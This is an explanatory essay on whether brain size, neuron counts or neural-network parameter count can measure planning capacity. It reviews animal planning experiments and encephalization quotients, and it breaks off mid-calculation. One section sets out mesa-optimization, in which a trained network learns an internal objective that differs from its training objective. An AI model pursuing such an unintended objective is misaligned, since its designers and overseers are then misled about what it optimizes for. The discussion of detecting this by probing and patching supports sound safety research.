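# Brain size, neuron counts and parameter count as measures of planning capacity

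## Planning, mesa-optimization and the use of size as a proxy

Biologists often use the size of an animal's brain, or the number of neurons in it, as a proxy for its capacity to plan, and then ask which conditions of life favoured that capacity. AI safety researchers ask much the same about artificial neural networks, because a network that plans might plan towards something its designers never intended. The obvious counterpart of brain size seems to be parameter count, which is how many numbers inside the network training adjusts to improve its performance. Whether parameter count is a good proxy for planning capacity depends on what planning is and how anyone could detect it.

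### One route, solved two ways

Planning means choosing an action by first working out the consequences of several possible ones. For example, an animal reaches a fork where the left path leads to a clearing and then a wall, and the right path leads to a stream, then a tree, then food, three moves from the fork. If the animal plans, it works out where both paths lead and turns right because that path leads to food.

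An animal that turns right at a fork and finds food may have chosen its path by search, a process that generates candidate actions or plans, evaluates them against a criterion and selects one. In that case the animal has something like a map. Before moving, it runs through the left path (clearing, wall, no food) and the right path (stream, tree, food) and compares the two endings. It then turns right.

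The animal may instead have no map, only a number for each move at each place, representing the reward that the move tends to bring. The numbers all start at zero. On the first trip the animal finds the food by chance, and the number for the last move, from tree to food, rises to 1. On the second trip the move from stream to tree also gets a 1, because it leads to a place where a move worth 1 is available. On the third trip the right turn at the fork gets a 1 for the same reason. (Real learning usually shifts each number only part of the way, so it takes many more trips.) From then on the animal turns right because it compares 0 for left with 1 for right, without any reference to the stream, the tree or the food.

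Reinforcement learning, the theory of learning from reward, calls the two procedures model-based and model-free choice. Model-based choice uses a representation of how actions change the world. Model-free choice uses stored values of actions learned from past reward. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes the drawbacks of each. Searching a deep tree of possible futures takes memory and time, and errors accumulate with every step. A stored value is easy to look up but doesn't record which outcome it came from, so it stays the same when that outcome loses its worth. The paper proposes that the brain runs both procedures and relies on whichever is more certain at the time.

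The difference shows up when circumstances change. In the experiments that Daw and colleagues review, hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets less appealing, by feeding the rats their fill or pairing the food with illness, and return the rats to the lever. No pellets arrive during this test, so the rats cannot learn anything new about the results of pressing. Moderately trained rats press much less, as they would if they were working out where pressing leads. Rats with long training on one lever and one food keep pressing as before, but rats with equally long training on two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to the change. So the same movement in the same species may or may not be guided by its expected outcome, depending on the animal's history and the task.

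Seed, Clayton and colleagues give the general form of such tests in *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making*. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if it responds at once to a change in the goal's value, without new experience of the action's consequences, and also responds when the action stops causing the outcome. Passing is hard to interpret because psychologists have associative accounts of many apparent cases of planning. In these accounts, links between stimuli, actions and rewards grow stronger, and nothing simulates the future.

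An agent can also combine the two procedures. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) describes a "plan-until-habit" scheme, which simulates the future to a limited depth and then uses stored values for whatever lies beyond. At the fork, one simulated move to the stream plus a stored value for the stream is enough to choose the correct turn. An animal or a network can therefore solve a three-move problem without simulating all three moves.

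### What a mesa-optimizer adds

A neural network can in principle learn either procedure, because training rewards good output however the network produces it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the standard vocabulary for the case where it learns to search. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The usual training process is an optimizer that searches through parameter settings, and they call it the base optimizer. If the network it finds also runs an optimization process, that network is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below"). Their example from nature is evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness and produced human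 brains that search for ways to get other things. They say this analogy would not survive intense scrutiny.

The objective inside the network, the mesa-objective, can differ from the one used to score it in training. Suppose a network learns to reach doors in a set of mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, a network searching for red things will navigate competently to the furniture. This is why mesa-optimization matters more for safety than planning alone does.

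Planning and mesa-optimization overlap a great deal, and Hubinger and colleagues count planning algorithms among the optimizers, but mesa-optimization requires more. A network plans if it works out what would follow from turning left and from turning right, however it then chooses between them. To be a mesa-optimizer, it must also represent what counts as a good outcome and use that representation to score the candidates in its search. A network could instead feed its predicted outcomes into a set of learned reactions, with no such standard represented anywhere. It would still plan in the sense used above, but it would be hard to say what it was optimizing for. How explicit the representation has to be is disputed, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer".

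Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, and its output alone does not reveal this. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. The person who designed it did the optimizing. One can describe any system's behaviour as pursuing some objective, even a brick's, if the objective is defined as whatever the brick does.

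### Conditions that favour mesa-optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues sort the conditions into those of the task and those of the base optimizer. On the side of the task, the main one is diversity. They argue for it with a small model. An environment has *N* instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has *P* bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit halves the space of remaining candidates. It can spend *f(x)* of those bits on producing a network that applies *x* bits of search to whatever instance it meets, and the rest goes into tuning fixed responses, spread thinly over all the instances. Training then settles on

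$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose that each bit of search requires 50 bits of training, an invented figure. With 10 instances, adding one bit of search takes 5 bits of tuning away from each instance and gives back 1, so fixed responses do better. With 100 instances, it takes away half a bit and gives back 1, so search does better. The crossover is at 50 instances. In the paper's terms, this is a toy model with questionable assumptions, including that the training needed to build a searcher does not depend on *N*. *x* is also limited by the computation available to the network when it runs.

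Tasks that need complicated behaviour also favour search if training prefers simple solutions. A general procedure for finding paths has a shorter description than a list of every turn through a long maze, so a strong enough preference for short descriptions could produce a search procedure even from training on a single maze. The paper adds that a network that has to predict people, who often optimize, may acquire machinery for reasoning about optimization and reuse it. Narrow tasks make search less likely to emerge. For example, simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training on the game doesn't reward search.

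The conditions on the side of the training process are these.

| Feature of the training process or network | Effect on mesa-optimizers | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Favours them where it is high | Training proceeds by small improvements, so a path of nearly steady gains has to lead to the search procedure |
| Model capacity | Favours them | Training can find a wider range of algorithms |
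| Preference for simplicity | Favours them | A search procedure is a compressed form of a complicated policy |
| Penalty on running time | Works against them | It becomes cheaper to prepare responses during training |
| Memory between steps | Favours them | The network can keep intermediate results and compute for longer |
| Search already programmed in by the designers | Works against them | Learned search has less left to contribute |

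Model capacity is the listed factor closest to size, but the two are distinct. The paper's examples of high capacity are recurrent networks, which pass activations from one time step to the next, and neural Turing machines. These examples illustrate access to a wide range of computations rather than a larger number of parameters. The paper also notes that a network's size limits how complex a function it can represent, so training a small network to perform well favours compressed policies. In the version posted on the AI Alignment Forum, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues say that "algorithmic range" makes mesa-optimizers easier to reach, and they list limited size separately, as one of the biases towards simplicity. On that reading, a small network could be more likely to contain a search procedure than a large one that can memorize its responses. The theory therefore leaves open whether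 a higher parameter count makes mesa-optimization more or less likely. The paper deliberately offers theoretical considerations instead of experiments, and Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

### The inference from size to planning

To study what favours planning, comparative biologists often pick a pressure, a feature of the environment thought to reward planning over fixed responses, such as food in scattered patches, large social groups, or ground where predator and prey can see each other from far off between obstacles. They score many species on the pressure and correlate the scores with some measure of brain size. If the species under more pressure have larger brains, the researchers conclude that the pressure favoured the capacity to plan. This method assumes that brain size reflects planning capacity, without testing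 it.

The 2019 conditions suggest running the same study on networks, with training regimes in place of habitats. An experimenter can vary the diversity of the tasks at will and train the same network from scratch many times, which nobody can do with a lineage of primates. But the experimenter normally fixes the parameter count before training begins, so pressure during training cannot increase it the way natural selection can increase brain size. The study therefore needs another measure of the pressure's effect.

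Any measure of planning capacity will be a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for one that is not. It must rise with planning capacity, must not rise for other reasons, and must mean the same thing in all the groups being compared. Height, for example, is a fair proxy for age in children because it rises with age. But it also rises with good food and tall parents, and the same height corresponds to different ages in different populations.

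Failing each of these demands causes a different problem. A proxy that follows the capacity only loosely will hide real effects in noise. One that rises for other reasons can produce a false effect. If large-bodied species tend to live in large groups, and have large brains because they have large bodies, then group size will correlate with brain size whether or not any of them plans. And if the meaning of the proxy shifts between groups, comparisons across groups are worthless, even though comparisons within a group may be sound. Seed and colleagues illustrate this last problem with an example about preference rather than planning. Starlings prefer a key that they learned about when hungry over one they learned about when partly fed, even if the first makes them wait longer, and their pecking shows that they remember both delays accurately. Locusts show the same preference for an odour they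 met when hungry, but apparently because hunger changes the response of their odour receptors. Preference scores alone would not reveal this difference.

### Looking inside a network

Researchers can examine a network's internals instead of measuring it from outside. They can record its activations, the numbers that its internal units produce for a given input, and investigate what information the activations carry and what effect that information has.

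A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read particular information from a network's activations. For a network given the fork problem, a researcher might collect activations from thousands of mazes, label each maze by whether the dead end is on the left or the right, and test whether a probe trained on this data can predict the label for new mazes. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by any later step. *What do your logits know?* (2026) makes the same distinction between availability and causal use.

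Probes can mislead in other ways. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that succeeds by detecting which word is present, since words and categories are correlated. In the maze, a probe for dead ends might be detecting the length of the left path. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports from earlier work that a more complex probe risks inferring features that the network itself never uses. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls a failed probe poor evidence of absence. The information may be present in a form that the probe cannot detect.

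Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information that its activations seem to encode. The researcher replaces some activations with others and checks whether the output changes as predicted. For instance, activations that seem to encode "dead end on the left" might be replaced with the matching ones from a run in which the dead end was on the right. If the network now turns left into the wall, the information was helping to steer the turn. A reflex that avoids dead ends would pass this test too, so to show search, researchers also have to find the consequences of more than one possible move represented inside the network, and show that changing them changes which move the network chooses.

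## Behavioural tests of planning in apes, birds, insects and spiders

Psychologists study planning in apes and ravens by looking at what the animal does now about a situation it will meet later, because they cannot watch it imagine the future. Most of their experiments follow a design that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler suggested for chimpanzees. *Great apes can defer exchange* (Osvath and Persson, 2013) describes this design as having a reward in one room and the means of getting it in another, with the animal able to enter the two rooms only at different times. An animal that takes the right object along is acting towards a goal it cannot see.

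Psychologists call this the spoon test, after a story about a girl who dreams that she cannot eat the pudding at a party because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed.

### Saving a tool for later

In the usual version of the test, an experimenter first trains the animal to get food out of an apparatus with a particular object, such as a stick. The experimenter then closes off the apparatus and lets the animal choose between that object and several useless ones. After a delay, which the animal often spends in another room, the apparatus becomes available again, and an animal that chose the right object can use it to get the food.

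In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested whether five bonobos and five orangutans would save a tool for later use. The apes first learned to insert a tube into an apparatus, over at least 11 training trials. In the test they could see the apparatus but not reach it. After they had picked objects, the keepers ushered them out and removed whatever they had left behind. The apes returned an hour later. Over 16 trials, they chose the tube more often than the 25% expected by chance. They also did better than chance in 12 trials with a 14-hour delay, and in 16 trials with a hook instead of the tube and a one-hour delay.

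The last experiment was a control in which new apes received the reward for bringing the hook back, without having to use it. Mulcahy and Call reasoned that if apes carry tools only because carrying them has led to food, these apes should do as well as the earlier ones. They returned with the hook in only 2 of 16 trials, and Mulcahy and Call concluded that the earlier apes had been planning.

Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath tested five ravens in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017). The ravens learned to drop a stone into an apparatus, in at least 8 trials, and to hand a bottle cap to a human in exchange for food, in 35 trials. They also had five minutes with the useless objects, during which nothing they did with them brought any food. The tests then ran in this order:

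| Test | Objects on offer | Chance level | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Stone or bottle cap, three useless objects | 25% | 15 minutes |
| Second | The same, plus a small piece of food | 20% | 15 minutes |
| Third | Stone or bottle cap, three useless objects | 25% | 17 hours |
| Fourth | The same, plus a small piece of food | 20% | None |

The ravens chose correctly far more often than chance in the first test and did somewhat worse when they could have eaten the small piece of food immediately. They were nearly perfect in the last two tests. Passing up the small piece of food for a stone looks like self-control as part of a plan, since the stone is inedible and useful only later.

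### How a stone gains value

The objection to both experiments is that the animals had learned to like the right object before the test. Lind (2018) made this objection precise in *What can associative learning do for planning?* by simulating the same events with a model of associative learning.

The model stores two kinds of number. An action value, $v_{S\to B}$, estimates how good it is to perform behaviour *B* on meeting stimulus *S*. A stimulus value, $w_S$, estimates how good it is to meet *S* at all. Suppose the animal meets *S*, performs *B* and ends up facing a new stimulus *S′*. Both numbers then move part of the way towards the worth of *S′*:

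$$\Delta v_{S\to B} = \alpha_v\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - v_{S\to B})$$

$$\Delta w_S = \alpha_w\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - w_S)$$

Here $u_{S'}$ is the inborn value of *S′*, which is high for food and zero for a stone. The learning rates $\alpha_v$ and $\alpha_w$ set how far the numbers move each time. The animal chooses among behaviours with the probability

$$\Pr(S\to B) = \frac{\exp(\beta v_{S\to B})}{\sum_{B'} \exp(\beta v_{S\to B'})}$$

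If $\beta$ is zero, all behaviours are equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the animal more reliably chooses the behaviour with the highest action value.

The second equation matters most because it allows a stimulus that regularly comes before food to acquire a value of its own and then reward whatever behaviour leads to it. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. Animal trainers use it when they sound a clicker before each treat until the animal will work for the click.

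In the raven experiment the sequence is: see the stone, take it, see the apparatus, drop the stone in, get the food. Lind set both learning rates to 0.2, $\beta$ to 1, the starting value of every action to 1 and the value of the good food to 6. If all stimulus values start at 0, and we ignore a small cost that Lind attached to each action, successful training trials change the numbers like this:

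| Trials completed | Value of the apparatus | Value of taking the stone | Value of the stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 1.14 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 4.03 | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| 8 | 4.99 | 3.15 | 2.98 |

On the first trial, taking the stone leads to an apparatus whose value is still 0, so the value of taking the stone falls from 1 to 0.80. The food then raises the value of the apparatus to 1.20. On the second trial, taking the stone leads to an apparatus with a value of 1.20, so the value of taking the stone begins to rise. This is how the stored numbers spread backwards from the food at the fork in the maze.

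Lind also assumed five unrewarded experiences with the useless objects, which lower the value of taking one from 1 to 0.33. When a raven with these values first faces one stone and three useless objects, the choice rule gives it an 85% probability of taking the stone, compared with 25% by chance. For the bottle cap, after 35 training trials, the value of taking it is 5.98 and the probability is 99%. Even if the small piece of food is also on offer, and the value of taking it has reached its maximum of 2, the raven shows "self-control" and takes the bottle cap 97% of the time, because taking the cap has a higher value.

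Without the second equation, this no longer works. Taking the stone never leads directly to food, so its value only falls, to 0.17 after eight trials. The raven would choose the stone 22% of the time, and would mostly take the small food when it was there. Lind found the same in the full simulations. The reduced model, a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a classic theory of conditioning, could not account for either study. Lind thinks researchers often reject associative explanations too quickly because they consider only simple versions like this one.

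The model can account for the long delays because both kinds of value are long-term memories. A raven that has learned to trade bottle caps still remembers this the next day. Lind compares the stone task to teaching a dog to put its toys in a basket.

### What the simulations matched

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study, with the same learning settings throughout. The simulated animals chose the right object more often than chance. Like the real apes, the simulated apes improved over the first two experiments and did worse when the hook replaced the tube. The simulated ravens did well at first, less well when the small food appeared, and nearly perfectly at the end. As in the real studies, the ravens succeeded more often overall than the apes, which had less training and no chance to learn beforehand that the other objects were useless.

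The simulations did not match the real animals in every detail. The simulated ravens did worse with the stone than the real ones, perhaps because the real ravens had grown up around humans and knew many objects and experimental set-ups. When the small food appeared, the real ravens' performance with the bottle cap dropped more than the simulated ravens' did. The worst mismatch was in the apes' control experiment, where simulated apes brought the hook back more often than the real ones. Lind suggests that a larger penalty for carrying the hook would narrow the gap, and that the long interval between picking it up and getting the food may have weakened the link between them. But he also says the result is hard to interpret, because two of the four apes never attempted the task.

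These results do not rule out planning. Lind did not compare his model with one that plans, which would presumably also choose the stone. He concludes that one cannot rule out associative learning as a complete explanation of both studies.

Part of the disagreement is about what "planning" means. Lind quotes a definition from Osvath and Kabadayi under which an animal plans flexibly if it makes decisions about futures it cannot currently perceive, in a domain for which it has no predisposition. The associative model meets this definition, although it cannot simulate different outcomes. It does not meet the stricter definition used here, which requires working out what several possible actions would lead to.

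Lind recommends running the tests without rewards, as in experiments that change the value of an outcome. Researchers could make the ravens' good food unappealing, then offer them the stone before they could use it again. A raven that worked out that the stone would get it that food would immediately lose interest in the stone. In the model, the value of taking the stone would stay at 3.15 until the raven had gone through the sequence again and found the food disappointing.

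### Tests in which every tool has a history of reward

Another way to deal with the objection is to make several objects valuable, with the right one depending on the problem ahead. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) did this in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. Their team included both supporters and critics of animal planning, and they registered the design in advance. They cite a study in which children under five had to choose between two high-value objects, only one of which would solve a problem they had just seen. The children chose at random, even though they remembered the problem.

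Nine crows began training and learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a collapsing platform, and a hook with a food dispenser. Six of them then learned a routine that, at this stage, always used the tube. For one minute they saw the tube with food inside, and then they moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later they chose one of five objects, and ten minutes after that they could return to the tube. If the tube contained meat, the crow did best to take the stick. If it contained only apple and the five objects included meat, the crow did best to take the meat immediately.

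Four crows learned to do this. In the test, they saw either the platform or the dispenser, on alternating trials, and chose from a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and a small piece of apple. The stick had recently brought the most food, so a crow that chose the most rewarded object would have taken the stick every time. A crow choosing at random would be right in 20% of trials. One crow chose correctly 9 times out of 10, two did so 7 times and the fourth 3 times. The crows never chose the ball or the apple and may have learned in training to ignore them, so Boeckle and colleagues repeated the analysis as if there had been only three options, and the three highest-scoring crows still did better than chance.

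This rules out a fixed preference for one tool, but a more complicated association could still explain the crows' choices. The crows already knew that stones go with the platform. If a crow still remembers the platform after five minutes, that memory could make the stone more attractive without the crow imagining anything about the next ten minutes. Boeckle and colleagues think an associative explanation is unlikely because of the time gaps, but they cannot completely exclude it. They suggest letting the crow see the apparatus removed or destroyed before it chooses. A crow that understands what is coming should then take the apple, while a crow that only associates the platform with the stone should still take the stone.

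*New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types* reports a more direct test of conditioned reinforcement in the same species. Crows had learned to drop large stones rather than small ones into a tube of water to bring floating food within reach. They chose the large stone in 88% of their first 20 drops. If large stones had become attractive in themselves, the crows should also have preferred to search for food in a tube with a large stone in front of it. They chose that tube in only 46% of 20 trials. This is some evidence against the simplest associative account, although an association between a stone and dropping it need not carry over to a searching task.

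Osvath and Persson make a related argument about chimpanzees, based on an earlier study by Dufour and Sterck. In that study, experimenters rewarded chimpanzees many times for handing over a certain object, but the chimpanzees failed to collect it when the exchange would take place only later. If past reward were all that mattered, they should have collected it. But Osvath and Persson's own experiment, with two chimpanzees and two orangutans, found that these species can collect a trained object for a later exchange. The earlier failure may therefore have had more to do with the set-up than with how chimpanzees think about the future. For example, an object that has only ever been useful when a human was present may be less attractive in an empty room.

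How an animal looks after a tool can also be evidence of planning. *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use* (Mulcahy, 2018) describes Riau, a zoo orangutan who began, without training, to wedge a long, heavy stick into the mesh of his enclosure between uses. In the experiment, Riau raked in two pieces of fruit at a time and then waited a minute with the fruit container out of sight. He hung up the stick in 59 of 60 trials when he had seen that fruit remained, but in 1 of 12 when he had seen that the container was empty. He never hung up a small, light stick, which was easy to hold.

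Nobody had specifically rewarded Riau for hanging up the stick, so training explains this less easily than it explains the choice of a stone. However, he also stayed at the table when he could expect more fruit and left when he couldn't. Orangutans may just hang up a heavy stick while they wait. The result shows that he expected to use the stick within a minute or so, but not that he compared the outcomes of hanging it up and dropping it.

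### Jays and parrots

Jays hide food and recover it later, so their natural behaviour concerns the future. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, review experiments in which scrub-jays remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago, and used this to search for either insect larvae, which spoil, or nuts, which don't.

In 2007 Raby, Alexis, Dickinson and Clayton tested whether scrub-jays hide food according to future need. The birds spent some mornings in a compartment where they got breakfast and others in a compartment where they didn't. One evening they unexpectedly received pine nuts that they could hide in either compartment, and they hid more in the one without breakfast. In a second experiment the birds always got peanuts for breakfast in one compartment and dog food in the other. They tended to hide each food in the compartment where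 it wasn't served for breakfast.

The jays may have been planning a varied breakfast, or they may have been following a simpler rule, which is to hide a food where they have found little of it before. In 2021 Amodio, Brea and colleagues, including Clayton, designed an experiment with Eurasian jays in which this rule and planning predicted different distributions of hidden food. In two experiments, the jays' behaviour matched neither prediction, and they spread their food more or less evenly over the available places. The design and species differed from those of the 2007 experiment, so this does not show that the original result was a fluke. But if jays plan where to hide food, there should have been some sign of it here. As part of another project, also published in 2021, Amodio and colleagues repeated earlier experiments on how jays protect their food from onlookers and found little evidence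 of the original effects. That project concerned what jays understand about other birds, but the earlier claims about planning rest on similarly small groups.

Even a reliable result would be hard to extend to other tasks. Lind regards food hiding as outside the scope of his model, partly because jays probably have inborn specializations for it and partly because the model has no separate states for hunger and the urge to hide food. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Why might animals remember?*, warn that different species may use different mental mechanisms to hide food, and that an animal may fail an artificial task despite having the relevant capacity. A jay could have a specialized ability to prepare for breakfast but not be able to prepare for using a new kind of tool.

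There is much less direct evidence for parrots. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022) covers more than 50 studies from four years, and the tasks closest to planning mostly involve waiting or trading. An African grey parrot called Griffin sometimes waited up to 15 minutes for a larger number of nuts. Parrots of four species gave up food they could have eaten immediately for a token that they could exchange for something better. When food and token were worth the same, however, about half of the African greys took the token anyway, which is poor planning but would be expected if the token had become attractive in its own right. The evidence from Goffin's cockatoos is closer to the spoon test. Osuna-Mascaró and colleagues reported in 2023 that some of these birds carry two different tools to a box that requires both, although they had already learned what each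 tool did.

### Can animals simulate a sequence?

The dispute has since moved from particular experiments to whether animals have the memory that planning would need. Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017), in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, collected 108 experiments in which birds and mammals of 14 species had to tell ordered sequences apart. The animals made systematic errors, such as confusing a red light followed by a green one with the reverse order, or with two green lights in a row. Some errors persisted after thousands of trials.

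Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, explain the errors by supposing that each stimulus leaves a memory trace that fades within seconds or minutes. After red and then green, the animal has a weak trace of red and a strong trace of green, but no separate record of their order. Lind and Jon-And apply this to zebra finches that learned to respond to the sound patterns ABA and BAB but not to four others, including BBA and AAB. To test whether the finches had learned the rule "starts and ends with the same sound", the experimenters played ABBA and BAAB, which fit the rule. The finches mostly ignored them. The most recent traces predict this, because ABBA ends with BBA and BAAB ends with AAB, and the finches had learned to ignore both endings.

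Lind and Jon-And argue that limited sequence memory makes evolutionary sense because the number of possible sequences grows so fast with their length. An animal with 10 behaviours has 1,000 possible sequences of three actions and 10 billion sequences of ten. If only one is rewarded, finding it by blind trial and error would take about that many attempts. Conditioned reinforcement lets an animal learn a long sequence one link at a time, without remembering the order of what it saw. In an article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, they also argued that animals cannot simulate the future, because mental simulation requires faithful memory for sequences.

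*Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck* (2025), a reply in the same journal, calls the evidence for such simulation in mammals and birds overwhelming, citing predictive maps, cognitive control and active sleep. The best-known evidence comes from rats. Davies and Clayton describe place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when the rat is at a particular location. As the rat runs through a maze, its place cells fire in a corresponding order. When it pauses at a decision point, they can fire in sequence again and can represent places other than its current location.

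Memory for an arbitrary pair of lights also seems to be the wrong test for at least some kinds of planning. The animal at the fork could remember separately that the stream leads to the tree and that the tree leads to food, and combine these facts when it needs them, without storing "stream, tree, food" as an ordered list. It would still have to keep track of where it was in the imagined route, but this is different from remembering which of two lights came first. So poor sequence memory could limit how far ahead an animal plans without preventing it from planning. However, the evidence from rats in mazes does not show that ravens simulate anything when they choose a stone.

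The evidence about sequence memory is in dispute. *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (Reindl and colleagues, 2025) reports that humans and chimpanzees find it easier to tell sequences apart when the order makes causal sense. Lind, Wartel and colleagues replied in a 2025 comment that these results support their own hypothesis. Neither side has yet shown what happens in a raven's brain between choosing the stone and using it.

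### Jumping spiders and bumblebees

*Portia* is a genus of small jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often by roundabout routes. In 1997 Tarsitano and Jackson tested *Portia* spiders on a raised platform from which they could see prey and two walkways. One walkway led to the prey and the other had a gap. To reach either walkway, the spiders had to climb down, where they could no longer see the prey. They chose the complete walkway more often than the broken one, even when they had to walk past the start of the broken one to reach it.

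Cross and Jackson extended this work in 2016 to 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders. Each spider sat on a tower surrounded by water and could see two boxes, one of which contained prey. Two walkways led from the base of the tower, one to each box. Once the spider left the tower, it could no longer see the prey, but all 15 species chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one.

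Lind's model does not obviously explain these choices, because no reward had made one walkway more valuable than the other. The spiders had to use what they saw from the top after they could no longer see it. But a very simple process may have been enough. Tarsitano and Andrew recorded where *Portia* looked before setting off and found that the spiders scanned along the routes. A spider could trace a path backwards from the prey, give up when it came to a gap, and find where the unbroken path began. It would then need to remember only that one place to head for as it climbed down the tower.

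Whether this counts as planning depends on what happens during the scan. The spider may follow both paths, register that only one leads to prey, and use this to choose, in which case it has worked out the consequences of two actions before taking one. Or its gaze may simply be drawn along unbroken edges and its legs follow the last thing it looked at, which would not be planning. Either process would lead it to the same walkway. Ruling out learning doesn't settle the question either, because animals can have inborn solutions. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) notes that chicks without relevant experience will move away from something they want to get around a barrier.

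Learning could more easily explain the most impressive bumblebee experiments. In 2017 Loukola and colleagues trained bees to move a small ball to the centre of a platform for sugar water. Other bees watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls, because the experimenters had glued the nearer two in place. When all three balls were free, the observers usually moved the nearest one, even if it was a different colour from the one they had seen moved, so they were not simply copying the demonstrator. But a bee that has learned that a ball in the centre means sugar, and that tends to go for nearby objects, would do the same without comparing the three routes.

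In 2024 Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box with two tabs. A bee had to push the blue tab out of the way before it could push the red one and reach the sugar. Bees with no demonstrator never learned to open it, and the bees trained as demonstrators learned only after the experimenters temporarily put a reward at the first step as well. Some bees then learned both steps by watching the demonstrators, without ever getting the extra reward. This is remarkable social learning, but an animal that could work out that moving the blue tab would free the red one should not need a reward for the first step. The bees' difficulty suggests that they were learning the sequence one step at a time. The spiders therefore provide better evidence than the bees of a choice made by looking ahead, although nobody has shown that spiders look ahead by more than one decision.

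### Consequences for comparisons of size

Correlating planning capacity with brain size requires a planning score for each species, and these experiments do not yet provide one. Ravens had a higher success rate than apes in the spoon test, but Lind's simulations reproduced this advantage with the same learning rule and settings for both species, by giving the simulated ravens more training. A difference in scores can therefore come from the experimenters' procedure even when capacity is the same, so the ravens' higher score does not show that planning is possible without a large brain or that something in the ravens' way of life favoured it.

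Pass or fail results are hard to compare across species. A raven that takes a stone, a jay that hides nuts, a spider that chooses a walkway and a bee that rolls a ball may be using different abilities, and some may not be planning at all. If brain size correlates with success on such tests, the correlation may reflect how quickly animals learn, how well they see or how long they can wait. If there is no correlation, the tests may just have measured different capacities in different species.

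## Brain mass, absolute and relative to body mass

Biologists can estimate the mass of a brain from the volume of an empty skull, so they have brain data for far more species than they could test for planning with a task such as the spoon test. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands*, for example, uses 11,554 museum specimens from 1,931 bird species.

Large animals tend to have large brains. An elephant's brain weighs 4.5 to 5 kg, three or four times as much as a human's, according to *The elephant brain in numbers*. Few biologists infer a matching difference in intelligence, and most comparative studies correct for body mass.

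The usual reason for correcting brain mass for body mass is that part of the brain runs the body, and a larger body needs more brain to run it. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* describes some of these demands. A large animal has more skin to feel with, and its nerve signals travel farther. It compensates for the distance with larger neurons, more insulation around their fibres, and more circuitry for predicting the results of its movements, because feedback arrives late. If the rest of the brain is free for other work, its size might be a better proxy for planning capacity than the size of the whole brain.

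### How the correction works

Dividing brain mass by body mass is too crude. Brains grow more slowly than bodies across a wide range of animals, a pattern that *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* calls Haller's rule, so a plain ratio favours small animals. Biologists have traditionally used a power law instead:

$$y = a x^b$$

Here *y* is brain mass, *x* is body mass, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to a set of species. If *b* is 2/3, an animal with 8 times the body mass of another should have 4 times the brain mass. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) describes two theoretical values for *b*: 0.67 if brain mass follows the body's surface area, and 0.75 if it follows the metabolic costs of the brain.

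Taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line:

$$\log y = \log a + b \log x$$

The residual is a species' vertical distance from this line. It is positive if the brain is heavier than the line predicts for that body mass, and many studies use it as their measure of relative brain size. They usually fit the line with a phylogenetic regression, which does not treat species as independent data points, because closely related species resemble each other through shared ancestry.

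Harry Jerison's encephalization quotient, or EQ, which he developed in 1973, expresses the same idea as a ratio of actual to expected brain mass. With masses in grams, his formula for mammals is

$$\mathrm{EQ} = \frac{y}{0.12\,x^{2/3}}$$

A mammal with an EQ of 1 has the brain mass that the formula predicts, and one with an EQ of 2 has twice as much. If a study calculates the EQ and the residual from the same line, the residual is the logarithm of the EQ.

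Humans have an EQ of 7 or 8, whales and dolphins about 3 and the African elephant 1.3. Ranking humans first is part of the measure's appeal, but it is weak evidence that the measure is right. Logan, Avin and colleagues criticise debates about brain evolution in *Beyond Brain Size* for favouring measures that rank humans first.

### The quotient for a raven and a chimpanzee

The result depends heavily on which species are used to estimate the constants. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) lists brain volumes of 14.5 cm³ for the raven and 368.4 cm³ for the chimpanzee. A cubic centimetre of brain weighs about a gram. Typical body weights are roughly 1.2 kg for a raven and 45 kg for a chimpanzee.

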